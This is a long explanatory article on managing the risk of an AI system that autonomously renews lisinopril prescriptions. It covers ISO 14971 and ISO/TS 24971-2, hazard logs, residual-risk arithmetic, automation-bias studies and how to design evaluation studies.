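Language models can invent facts. If the supplier added one to summarise the hospital letters, it might state that kidney function is normal when the letter never mentions it. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that such statements can go unnoticed in handover summaries, and that language models can carry an early mistake into later notes. At the next renewal, the software could treat the invented result as part of the patient's history. The article concludes that language models are unsuitable for autonomous treatment decisions. That conclusion is too broad to settle whether any particular use is acceptable, but the published research gives a team little help in making its own case. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization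 Using Large Language Models* found that only 20% of the studies it reviewed analysed failures, and only one examined the risks to patients.

Finally, software repeats its mistakes. A doctor who misunderstands potassium endangers their own patients, and a colleague may notice, but a faulty update to the lisinopril system affects every request until someone stops it. At 20,000 requests a year, that is about 770 in two weeks. Errors can also spread among patients if they learn that ticking "no side effects" is the quickest way to get tablets.

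### What ISO/TS 24971-2 adds

Manufacturers now have an international guide to many of these hazards, ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO published on 17 June 2026. It grew out of TIR34971, a guide developed by BSI, the British standards body, and AAMI, an American association for medical technology. AAMI (2023) announced TIR34971, and BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) explains that the two bodies always meant it to become the basis of international guidance. TechNation lists bias, data security, overtrust and systems that keep learning among TIR34971's main topics. Both guides leave the process of ISO 14971 unchanged and add advice on machine learning to each stage.

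Its annex on autonomy sets out six levels, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning, alongside the four-function division from IEC/TR 60601-4-1. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) considers the most useful part to be another annex, a table whose 15 rows link hazards to chains of events, harms and possible controls. NSF also points out that the document rarely explains how much of a problem is too much, or how to measure it. For instance, the document mentions sample sizes and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance but doesn't develop either.

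ISO's August 2025 draft described AI devices that carry out treatment steps with little or no direct user action, "but only with human oversight". The February 2026 draft instead calls human oversight "critical for their safe application". The newer wording is less absolute, but a team that removes the check on individual decisions should still expect to explain what oversight remains.

The specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. NSF finds this hard to reconcile with the document's definitions, since a language model is a machine-learning model that an algorithm trained on data. The boundary of this exclusion is especially unclear for a language model that may only answer "renew" or "escalate". A team with such a system still has to follow ISO 14971 if the system is a medical device. The team can start from the specification's table of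 hazards, but it has to add the hazards of language models, such as invented facts, and explain in its risk file where it set that boundary.

### Choosing and testing the controls

ISO's draft gives machine-learning examples for each step in ISO 14971's order of preference. A data field that accepts only realistic values is safe design, an alarm is a protective measure, and a plan for handing control back to the user is information, the last resort. The draft also lists human oversight as a protective measure. Autonomous actions lack much of that protection, so the design has to reduce more of the risk.

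In the sepsis study, Festor and colleagues found four dangerous scenarios and retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty for each. Its dangerous choices fell from 20,079 to 18,929, compared with 21,489 for the doctors. Most remained because a penalty makes the model less likely to make a dangerous choice but doesn't rule it out. A fixed rule outside the model could block the maximum vasopressor dose every time. But in scenarios where a patient needs treatment and gets none, blocking doesn't help, so the rule has to call a doctor.

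Every control needs a test and can itself cause harm. The table lists the main options for the lisinopril system in the standard's order of preference.

| Control | How to verify it | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Design:** a narrower patient group, without anyone who could become pregnant | Send test requests from just inside and just outside the group | The excluded patients wait longer and may run out of tablets |
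| **Design:** hard exclusions in fixed code that the model cannot override | Test a record for every exclusion, then real patients who have the condition | Staff assume that the list covers everything |
| **Design:** kidney and potassium results from the past six months | Use samples dated one day either side of the limit | Patients who struggle to get to a laboratory lose their treatment |
| **Protection:** escalation when the model is uncertain | Check whether the model's wrong decisions are among the uncertain ones | Clinicians get too many cases and approve them by habit |
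| **Protection:** a 24-hour delay before the prescription leaves | Plant errors and count how many are stopped in time | A patient with no tablets waits another day |
| **Protection:** a way to cancel a prescription | Time a drill with several pharmacies | Someone cancels the wrong prescription |
| **Information:** a message on when to stop the tablets | Ask patients to explain in their own words what they would do | Worried patients stop tablets that they need |

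ISO 14971 requires verifying both that the control is in place and that it works. Suppose that hospital data show that 100 of the clinic's patients have heart failure, but the clinic's own records have the code for only 88. The software escalates all 88, so the programmers' test shows a perfect score. The control still misses the other 12 patients, and more testing with artificial records would not reveal this.

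Escalation is the easiest control for teams to choose, but it can fail if overused. If the new rules send 30% of the 20,000 requests to a human, clinicians receive 6,000 a year, or 24 each working day. If they can answer only 20 a day, the backlog grows by four a day and reaches 80 after a month. Patients run out of tablets while waiting, and clinicians start to hurry. The team should measure how many cases its clinicians can handle properly before setting the uncertainty threshold. If the safe threshold produces more cases than that, the clinic needs to add staff or limit the system to a narrower patient group.

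Holding a prescription for, say, 24 hours helps only if an error can be caught in that time; otherwise it just postpones the error. The software should check the record again just before sending the prescription, so that it can stop the renewal if a new blood result shows a problem. The delay should also be shorter for patients who are about to run out of their medication.

Undoing one prescription is much easier than undoing 770. For a fault that affects many patients, the clinic needs a switch that stops all renewals, a list of everyone whose prescription was renewed under the faulty version, and enough staff to call them. ISO's draft adds a way to return to an earlier version of the software, and recommends rehearsing the return and checking that it creates no new risks and worsens no existing ones.

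### Four rows of the hazard log

The team records the results in a hazard log. Each row covers one hazardous situation and lists the one person responsible for it. The rows below are for the revised lisinopril system. Once the team has the numbers, it adds the estimated risk and the name of whoever accepts it.

| Hazard and hazardous situation | Harm | Controls | Verification | What remains | Owner |
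|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H1.** Lisinopril raises potassium. The patient's kidneys have failed since the last test, and the software renews. | Dangerous heart rhythm, possibly death | Kidney and potassium results from the past six months; second check of the record before sending | Samples dated either side of the limit; review of patients whose kidneys failed soon after a normal test | Kidneys that fail within six months of a normal result | Lead pharmacist |
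| **H2.** Lisinopril can injure a fetus. The patient is pregnant and the clinic does not know. | Injury to or death of the fetus | Escalation of every request from a patient who could become pregnant; a question about pregnancy for all others whose record is unclear | Test requests for each age and sex; comparison of records with patients' own answers | Patients whose record wrongly rules out pregnancy | Lead doctor |
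| **H3.** Lisinopril can make the face and throat swell. The hospital stopped it for this reason, but the clinic's list still shows it. | Blocked airway, possibly death | A question before each renewal on whether anyone has stopped or changed the drug; escalation after any hospital stay in the past 90 days | Trial of the question with patients; comparison of the clinic's list with hospital discharge letters | Patients who misunderstand the question, when no record of the hospital stay has reached the clinic | Lead doctor |
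| **H4.** High blood pressure goes untreated. The software escalates a request, and nobody answers before the tablets run out. | Stroke or heart attack | A question about how many tablets are left; same-day answers for urgent cases; an alarm to the clinic manager when a case is overdue | A simulated month at the expected volume, including a week with two clinicians on leave | Long staff shortages; patients who miscount their tablets | Clinic manager |

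## Estimating the risk that remains

The hazard log for the lisinopril system has no numbers yet. To add them, the team estimates how many unsafe requests get past each safeguard between the clinic's app and an injury to the patient. The system and the figures below are invented, but a real team would do the same arithmetic with results from its own tests.

### From an unsafe request to an injury

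The clinic receives 20,000 requests a year, of which 400 are unsafe. Three more figures lead to the number of injuries:

1. **The system's miss rate is 5%.** It wrongly renews 20 of the 400 and escalates the rest.
2. **The pharmacist stops 25% of the wrong renewals,** mostly because of a clash with another medicine. The other 15 reach patients.
3. **Serious harm follows in 4% of those patients.** Four per cent of 15 is 0.6.

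The residual risk is therefore 0.6 serious injuries a year, or 3 for every 100,000 requests. In the terms of ISO 14971, P1, the probability that an unsafe renewal reaches the patient, is 15 in 20,000, or 0.075%. P2, the probability that serious harm follows, is 4%. Their product is 0.003%.

An average of 0.6 injuries a year means about one every 20 months. If injuries occur independently, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. Even if the estimate were right, there would be about a 55% chance of no injuries in the first year, so a first year without one is only weak evidence that the risk is lower than estimated.

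Keeping P1 and P2 apart helps because they need different evidence. P1 comes from testing the software and counting the errors that pharmacists stop. P2 is a medical question, answered from studies of similar patients or, failing that, doctors' estimates. In its general guidance on ISO 14971, ISO (2020) breaks P1 down further, into a chain of independent events whose probabilities multiply. Its example is an electric shock: the insulation on a wire cracks, and the user switches the device on and then opens the cover. ISO also warns that the probability of a fault is not the probability of harm. In the lisinopril example, about 33 wrong renewals occur for every serious injury.

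In *Probability of Occurrence*, a 2023 forum exchange between Bills and O'Leary, O'Leary calls the split "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that it comes from an annex that creates no requirements. He is right that no rule demands it. A team may not need the split if it can count injuries directly, but it can't do that before launching its system.

### Severity, and what a coloured matrix hides

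The 4% combines injuries of very different severity. *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices* (Elahi, 2022) uses five severity levels and gives each kind of harm a probability at every level. The table applies this scale to the 15 patients a year who receive a wrong renewal, again with invented percentages.

| Level | Meaning | Example with lisinopril | Share of the 15 patients | Patients a year |
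|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Death | High potassium stops the heart | 0.4% | 0.06 |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or irreversible injury | Injury to a fetus | 0.6% | 0.09 |
| Major | Injury that needs medical or surgical treatment | Hospital treatment for high potassium | 3% | 0.45 |
| Minor | Temporary injury that needs no treatment | Bruises from a fall | 16% | 2.4 |
| Negligible | Inconvenience or passing discomfort | A dry cough | 30% | 4.5 |

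The first three levels make up the 4% that counts as serious. If the team reported only the total, a reader would not learn that the team expects about one death every 17 years.

Many teams instead place each risk in a matrix, a grid of severity against frequency with cells coloured green, yellow and red. The cells are often too coarse for the decision. In Elahi's template, the middle of five frequency ranks runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The system's risk is 3 injuries per 100,000 requests, so if the miss rate tripled, the risk would rise to 9 per 100,000 and stay in the same cell. The choice of unit can also change the cell even when the system stays the same. If each patient asks for four renewals a year, the 20,000 requests come from 5,000 patients, and the same 0.6 injuries become 12 per 100,000 patients, which is one rank higher.

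Multiplying the ranks, as teams do in FMEA, is also a mathematical mistake. Each middle rank stands for frequencies ten times those of the rank below, so the ranks behave like logarithms. Adding logarithms multiplies the underlying numbers, but the product of two ranks corresponds to no real quantity. In Elahi's detection ranks, for example, rank 3 means a 1% to 10% chance of detecting the failure, and rank 5 means a chance below 0.1%. Either way, at least nine in ten failures go unnoticed, so moving from rank 3 to rank 5 raises the real risk by at most 11% but raises the score by two thirds. Elahi uses the product only to decide which failures to work on first, and calculates the residual risk from probabilities.

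### The same chain for other forms of care

A risk of 3 in 100,000 is hard to judge without a comparator. The table shows two comparators, each calculated through the same chain with the same 400 unsafe requests, pharmacist and 4%.

| Form of care | Unsafe requests missed | Reach patients | Serious injuries a year | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician alone, who misses 8% | 32 | 24 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
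| The AI system alone, which misses 5% | 20 | 15 | 0.6 | 3 |
| The AI system and a clinician who catches half of its misses | 10 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The AI system acting alone is safer than a clinician working alone, but twice as risky as the AI system with a clinician who approves each renewal. Choosing the right comparator requires a judgment about what makes a risk acceptable, which can't be calculated.

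The pharmacist's share and the 4% P2 cancel out in these comparisons. If the true P2 were 8%, every row would double and the ranking would stay the same. They cancel out only if the AI system and the clinician miss similar patients. If serious harm followed in 6.4% of the patients whom the AI system missed, and still in 4% of those whom the clinician missed, each would cause 0.96 injuries a year, even though the AI system makes fewer mistakes.

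The team should then change one figure at a time to find out which ones the conclusion depends on:

| Change to the AI system's chain | Serious injuries a year | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 8% | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Miss rate of 15% | 1.8 | 9 |
| The pharmacist stops nothing | 0.8 | 4 |
| 4% of requests are unsafe, not 2% | 1.2 | 6 |
| Serious harm in 1% of patients, or in 10% | 0.15, or 1.5 | 0.75, or 7.5 |

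At a miss rate of 8%, the AI system is as risky as the clinician alone, and at 15% it is almost twice as risky. The claim that it is safer therefore needs good evidence that the miss rate is below 8%. A higher share of unsafe requests would affect the clinician just as much, so it would change the number of injuries but not which option is safer.

### Safeguards that share a blind spot

The estimate that the pharmacist stops 25% of unsafe prescriptions needs more suspicion than the other figures. Suppose it came from a study of all unsafe prescriptions, many of which involve a clash between medicines that a pharmacist can see. The AI system also has the medication list and has already stopped most of the prescriptions with such clashes. It mainly misses requests where the clinic's record is wrong or out of date, and the pharmacist has no better record. The pharmacist may therefore stop none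 of these, which would raise the harm from 0.6 to 0.8.

The correct calculation uses a conditional probability:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(pharmacist misses, given that the AI missed)

The team can use the pharmacist's ordinary miss rate as the second factor only if the pharmacist and the AI system fail independently. In the example, the clinician misses 8% of unsafe requests when working alone, and the AI system misses 5%. Multiplying these rates suggests that the two together miss 0.4%, which would cause about 0.05 serious injuries a year. The figure in the table is 0.3, six times as high, because the clinician catches only half of the unsafe requests that the system misses, not 92%.

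*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1980s experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder for any person or program to process. In screening mammography, for example, lesions that radiologists find difficult also tend to be difficult for AI.

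Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and a language model's before adopting the model. A clinician and the model decide the same cases, the clinician without seeing the model's answers, and evaluators count how often one or both are wrong. In their hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, the clinician errs in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, they would coincide in 0.71% of cases, but in the audit they coincide in 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a count. The lisinopril team could run a simpler version by mixing wrong renewals the system made in testing with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the pharmacists stop.

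Independence can also disappear once the clinician and the model see each other's work. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

A second AI model may be a weak replacement for the human check. In a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, which Amoei and colleagues also cite, the models' errors were more like each other's than like the physicians'. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models can find mistakes in clinical notes. They gave the models pairs of notes, one correct and one with a single error, and counted how often the model scored the flawed note lower. Across eight designs, this happened in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered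 fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Making a model list every fact in the consultation and then look for each one in the note worked better, but the most sensitive version still found only 36.9% of the notes with something missing. If the lisinopril system relied on summaries of hospital letters, a second model could easily pass a summary that left out the kidney failure.

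### How often clinicians catch the AI's errors

If an approving clinician catches half of the system's misses, as assumed in the example, the check prevents 0.3 serious injuries a year. At a catch rate of 10%, it would prevent 0.06. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output uncritically, lowers the catch rate, and several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured its effect.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the catch rate. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, looked at an AI answer with its sources, and then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer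 in 64.6% of cases. Physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the wrong answer resisted it in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought that at least one did resisted it in only 8 of 23, though these groups are small. The physicians also answered before they saw the AI's answer, whereas a clinician who approves drafts sees the AI's decision first and would probably catch fewer errors.

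Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians used the advice, which was optional.

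Warnings can recover some of the loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, also with errors in three. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating depends on other models detecting the error, so it is unlikely to help with errors that all the models miss.

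Other experiments found lower catch rates than Chanda and colleagues did. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nursing staff, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting them less. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older mammography experiment with the steepest fall in accuracy. Its 27 radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

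Wrong AI feedback also reduced accuracy more among inexperienced people in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study in which accuracy fell by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 points among all participants. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it suggested a wrong one. That gap overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it includes the benefit of correct ones.

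Some studies report very small effects, in large part because they also count the cases where the AI was right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised crossover trial, pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate among wrong suggestions was 10%. This is still much better than in the other experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments with correct advice, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

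Evidence from everyday practice is scarcer. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.27 errors per draft among the AI-written replies that clinicians used, 60% below the comparison figure of 0.69. Clinicians seem to filter out bad drafts, but an AI pipeline counted the errors, and clinicians may have chosen drafts for other reasons, such as tone.

If clinicians caught between one third and two thirds of the lisinopril system's errors, their check would prevent 0.2 to 0.4 serious injuries a year. The real figure could be lower. Two of the trials planted errors in half of the cases, whereas a clinician approving the system's renewals would see only 20 wrong ones a year among many thousands and could easily start approving them by habit.

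### Stating the uncertainty

A single figure of 0.6 injuries a year looks more certain than it is, so the team should give a range. Suppose its evidence is compatible with a miss rate of 2.5% to 10%, with 56% to 100% of wrong renewals getting past the pharmacist, and with serious harm in 1.6% to 10% of patients. The lowest values together give 0.09 injuries a year, and the highest give 4.

All three figures are unlikely to be at their worst at once. A simulation gives a more realistic range. The computer draws a value for each figure from its range, calculates the harm, repeats this thousands of times and reports the interval that contains 95% of the results. For figures that the team multiplies, there is also a shortcut. If each could be too high or too low by a factor k, the factor K for the product follows from

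(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + (ln k₃)²

The factors here are 2 for the miss rate, 1.33 for the pharmacist and 2.5 for P2, so K is about 3.3 and the range is about 0.2 to 2 injuries a year. The shortcut assumes the three figures vary independently and symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. If the system tends to miss the sickest patients, a high miss rate and a high P2 tend to occur together, so the range is wider.

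This range includes both comparators, 0.3 and 0.96, but the team may still be able to tell the three forms of care apart, because much of the uncertainty concerns P2 and the pharmacist, which affect all three alike. The team should calculate the ratio of the AI system's risk to each comparator's in every run of the simulation, and report the range of that ratio as well.

A range around an estimate does not correct for bias in the measurement. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), an AI system identified all 206 patients with important prescribing problems, a miss rate of zero, although its output was fully correct for only 46.9% of the 277 patients. The clinician decided which patients had problems while looking at the system's output, and a problem that both overlooked would have counted as no problem. The result also depends on the rule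 for counting errors. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an AI search of notes written by three AI scribes produced 13,678 candidate errors, but only 618 remained after a filter for importance and a review by two AI models instructed to refute them. A team that reports a miss rate of 5% should therefore also report who judged the requests unsafe, what those people could see, and what rule they used.

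### Adding up the hazards

The estimate of 0.6 serious injuries a year covers wrong renewals, which are the first three rows of the hazard log. Row H4, in which a patient runs out of tablets while waiting for an answer, needs a separate calculation. Suppose that the system escalates 6,000 requests a year, that the patient runs out in 1% of these cases, and that one in 600 of the patients who run out has a stroke or heart attack. H4 then adds 0.1 serious injuries a year, which brings the total to 0.7.

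The team can add expected numbers like this even if the hazards are related, as long as it counts no injury twice. It should keep a separate total for each severity level, because adding deaths to dry coughs gives a number with no useful meaning. It should also fill in the same rows for the comparators, since patients also wait in a clinic where clinicians answer every request.

Injuries can also come in clusters, which a yearly average does not show. If a faulty update let every unsafe request through for two weeks, about 15 of the 770 requests in that time would be unsafe, and 11 or 12 of those would reach patients. The expected harm would be 0.46 serious injuries, about three quarters of what wrong renewals cause in an ordinary year. The assessment of overall residual risk should list such an event separately, with its size and how quickly the clinic could stop it.

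### When nobody can estimate the probability

The team cannot know how often a supplier will release such an update. ISO's general guidance distinguishes random faults, such as a part wearing out, from systematic faults, such as a design error that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Experts have no agreed method for estimating how often systematic faults occur. The guidance advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing these faults, and allows them to judge a risk by its severity alone when they cannot estimate its probability.

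The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, required manufacturers to assume that the software fails with a probability of 100%. The Johner Institute calls this requirement highly problematic and notes that the 2015 version deleted it, although Elahi still finds similar advice in an annex. Elahi explains that the assumption does not make P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, 100%, because other events still have to happen before a patient is in danger.

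Assuming that the model fails completely is a useful test. If the lisinopril system missed all 400 unsafe requests, 300 would get past the pharmacist and 12 patients a year would suffer serious harm. If fixed exclusions outside the model still stopped 300 of the 400, that number would fall to 3. The exclusions would therefore prevent 9 serious injuries a year even if the model caught nothing, and the further reduction from 3 to 0.6 depends on the model.

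Language models make errors often enough for a team to count them in a test, but the error rate may be different in practice. Amoei and colleagues cite studies in which a model's accuracy changed when researchers reordered the clinical information, and in which repeated runs on identical input gave different answers. *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) adds that a system acting alone has to recognise its own limits and escalate, and that AI is much worse at this than at passing medical exams.

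A team that uses a language model should run each test request several times, with the information in different orders and wordings, and base its estimate on the worst results as well as the average. If the team still cannot defend a number, it should write "unknown" in the hazard log, next to the severity and the result of assuming complete failure. The team can also limit the harm that the model's errors can cause. If the model may stop a renewal but never approve one, an invented blood result cannot get a prescription renewed. At worst, the error sends a safe request to the clinicians' queue, and the team can estimate the harm from the delay.

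## Designing studies that can support the estimate

The calculation for the lisinopril system used an assumed miss rate of 5%, which a real team would have to measure. Many studies of medical AI could not provide it. Some test the software on exam questions, and others count how often it agrees with clinicians, which reveals little about the few requests that could injure someone.

### What each kind of study can show

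The table ranks six kinds of study by how close they come to the system's real effect on patients, starting with the most distant.

| Kind of study | What it can show about the system acting alone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test, on questions or written cases with known answers | The model knows that failing kidneys make lisinopril dangerous | Whether the system notices failing kidneys in a real record |
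| Retrospective test set, made of old requests | The miss rate on requests like those in the archive | Whether today's patients and data are the same |
| Silent trial, on live requests but with no effect on care | The miss rate on current requests at this clinic | How patients, pharmacists and clinicians behave once the system acts |
| Review of each decision before release | How well the system and a reviewer work together | The miss rate without the reviewer |
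| Review of each decision afterwards | Which errors get past the pharmacist in real use | Errors that the reviewer also overlooks, and harm that appears late |
| Randomised trial with patient outcomes | Whether patients do better or worse than with the comparator | Rare injuries, unless the trial is enormous |

A lower-ranked design can still be better for estimating some figures. For example, a silent trial can measure the miss rate better than a review before release, because reviewers are open to automation bias.

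Benchmarks are the weakest evidence because medical knowledge doesn't guarantee safe advice. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites AI systems that scored 86.5% and 95.0% on two sets of medical questions, and a study in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients to be unsafe. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic benchmark of 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Depending on the model, the AI made a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, usually by leaving out something important. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. But specialists had selected the cases and added missing information, and Wu and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to straightforward primary care, which includes most prescription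 renewals.

A retrospective test uses real records, but it can miss problems that appear only in live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that looks for blocked kidneys in ultrasound images of infants. On old images its AUC was 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In a silent trial on new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50 and the model labelled every kidney as blocked. The main cause was that the old images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. After the researchers converted the new images, the AUC rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in another silent trial. The first test could not have exposed the fault because its images came from the same archive as the training images.

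*Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) presents silent trials as a way for hospitals to get local evidence of performance and safety. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that at first hid its software's results from clinicians and later used the findings to prepare a safety case. The quality of these trials varies widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 trials and found that nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the AI's output against what was clinically true.

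Even a good silent trial cannot measure the harm that follows a miss. If the system would have renewed a dangerous prescription but the clinician refuses it, the patient comes to no harm, so the team learns nothing about P2, the probability that a miss leads to harm. A silent trial also cannot show whether patients will learn which answers get them tablets fastest, because they have no reason to do so until the system's decisions count.

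Randomised trials can measure harm, but few exist. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States. LaRocco and colleagues know of one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, in which physicians could veto the prescriptions.

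The other obstacle is the number of requests a trial would need. In the example, the AI system causes 3 serious injuries per 100,000 requests, and a clinician alone causes 4.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 1.9 million requests in each group. A realistic trial therefore has to count a more common outcome, such as high potassium or days without tablets. *AI as an intervention* recommends a similar approach for silent trials, which can measure an early outcome correlated with the one that matters.

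### Why agreement with clinicians is weak evidence

A supplier could report 98% concordance with clinicians even if its system caught no unsafe requests. In the example, 98% of requests are safe, so a program that renewed everything without checking any records would agree with a perfect clinician 98% of the time and miss all 400 unsafe requests. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be zero for this program. But kappa gives a needless escalation the same weight as a potentially fatal renewal.

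Clinicians also disagree with each other. When physicians in Wu and colleagues' study checked the same AI answers for particular actions, their average kappa was 0.784, where 1 is perfect agreement. The standard used to judge the AI can matter even more. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, 95% of a language model's recommendations matched the guidelines, but the three physicians who reviewed a sample of 20 cases agreed with only 65%. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 pieces of AI advice from 16 Kenyan clinics. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of it included a recommendation the physicians considered potentially harmful.

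A disagreement between the system and the clinician doesn't show which one was wrong. The clinician in the example misses 32 of the 400 unsafe requests. If the system correctly escalates one of those, its concordance with the clinician falls, whereas if both miss a patient's failing kidneys, it rises.

Because of automation bias, concordance is least reliable when the reviewer has seen the AI's answer. The measured miss rate falls as reviewers trust the system more. Suppose reviewers catch half of the system's 20 wrong renewals and accept the rest as safe. The measured miss rate will be 10 out of 390 unsafe requests, or 2.6%, about half the true rate.

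### Finding out which requests were really unsafe

The remedy starts with blinded review, in which clinicians decide on each request without seeing the system's decision or each other's. This removes the AI's influence but cannot supply facts missing from the record, so the study also needs an independent reference standard. This is evidence of the patient's true condition that neither the system nor the reviewers had when they decided. For lisinopril, it could be a fresh blood test, the hospital's own medication list and a phone call to the patient. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests similar options when experts disagree on a tissue diagnosis, including a consensus of several pathologists, additional laboratory tests and, where available, the patient's later outcome.

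The team has to check renewals as well as escalated requests, because every miss is a renewal. Blood tests for escalated patients would find more problems for the money, but none of those problems would be misses. If the system renews 14,000 requests a year and 20 of those renewals are wrong, the team will have to check about 700 renewals to find one error.

Reviewers should then grade each error by the harm it could cause. Wu and colleagues asked three physicians to rate every possible action on a nine-point scale, without seeing each other's ratings. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise the researchers moved it down one level. This prevents one unusually cautious physician from inflating the results, but it also downgrades errors that two of the three considered severe. A team estimating risk should report both the number of errors that all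 three physicians rated severe and the number that at least two did.

Language models can help grade answers if experts write the answer key. Wu and colleagues' automated grader compared each answer with the physicians' list of actions, and it agreed with physicians (kappa 0.804) at least as well as they agreed with each other. Models are much less reliable when they score safety without such a key. *No-Harm-Jury* cites work by Nasser in which the scores of different models hardly agreed, at 0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

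### What a run without errors proves

A team that finds no errors still has to ask how high the true rate could be. If the error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

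p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if the system makes no wrong renewals in 250 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 requests with none, it could be as high as 0.24%. These bounds don't measure the miss rate, because the system can make a wrong renewal only when a request is unsafe, and only 2% of requests are.

| Requests without a wrong renewal | Upper bound on wrong renewals, as a share of all requests | Unsafe requests among them | Upper bound on the miss rate |
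|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 | 45% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 25 | 11% |
| 2,950 | 0.1% | 59 | 5% |

The last column uses the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because the approximation is poor for very small samples. A run of 1,250 requests without an error is too short to show that the system is as good as the clinician, who misses 8% of unsafe requests. Showing that would take 36 unsafe requests without a miss, or about 1,800 requests in total. The test is also hard to pass, because a system with a true miss rate of only 2% has just a 30% chance of catching 59 unsafe requests in a row.

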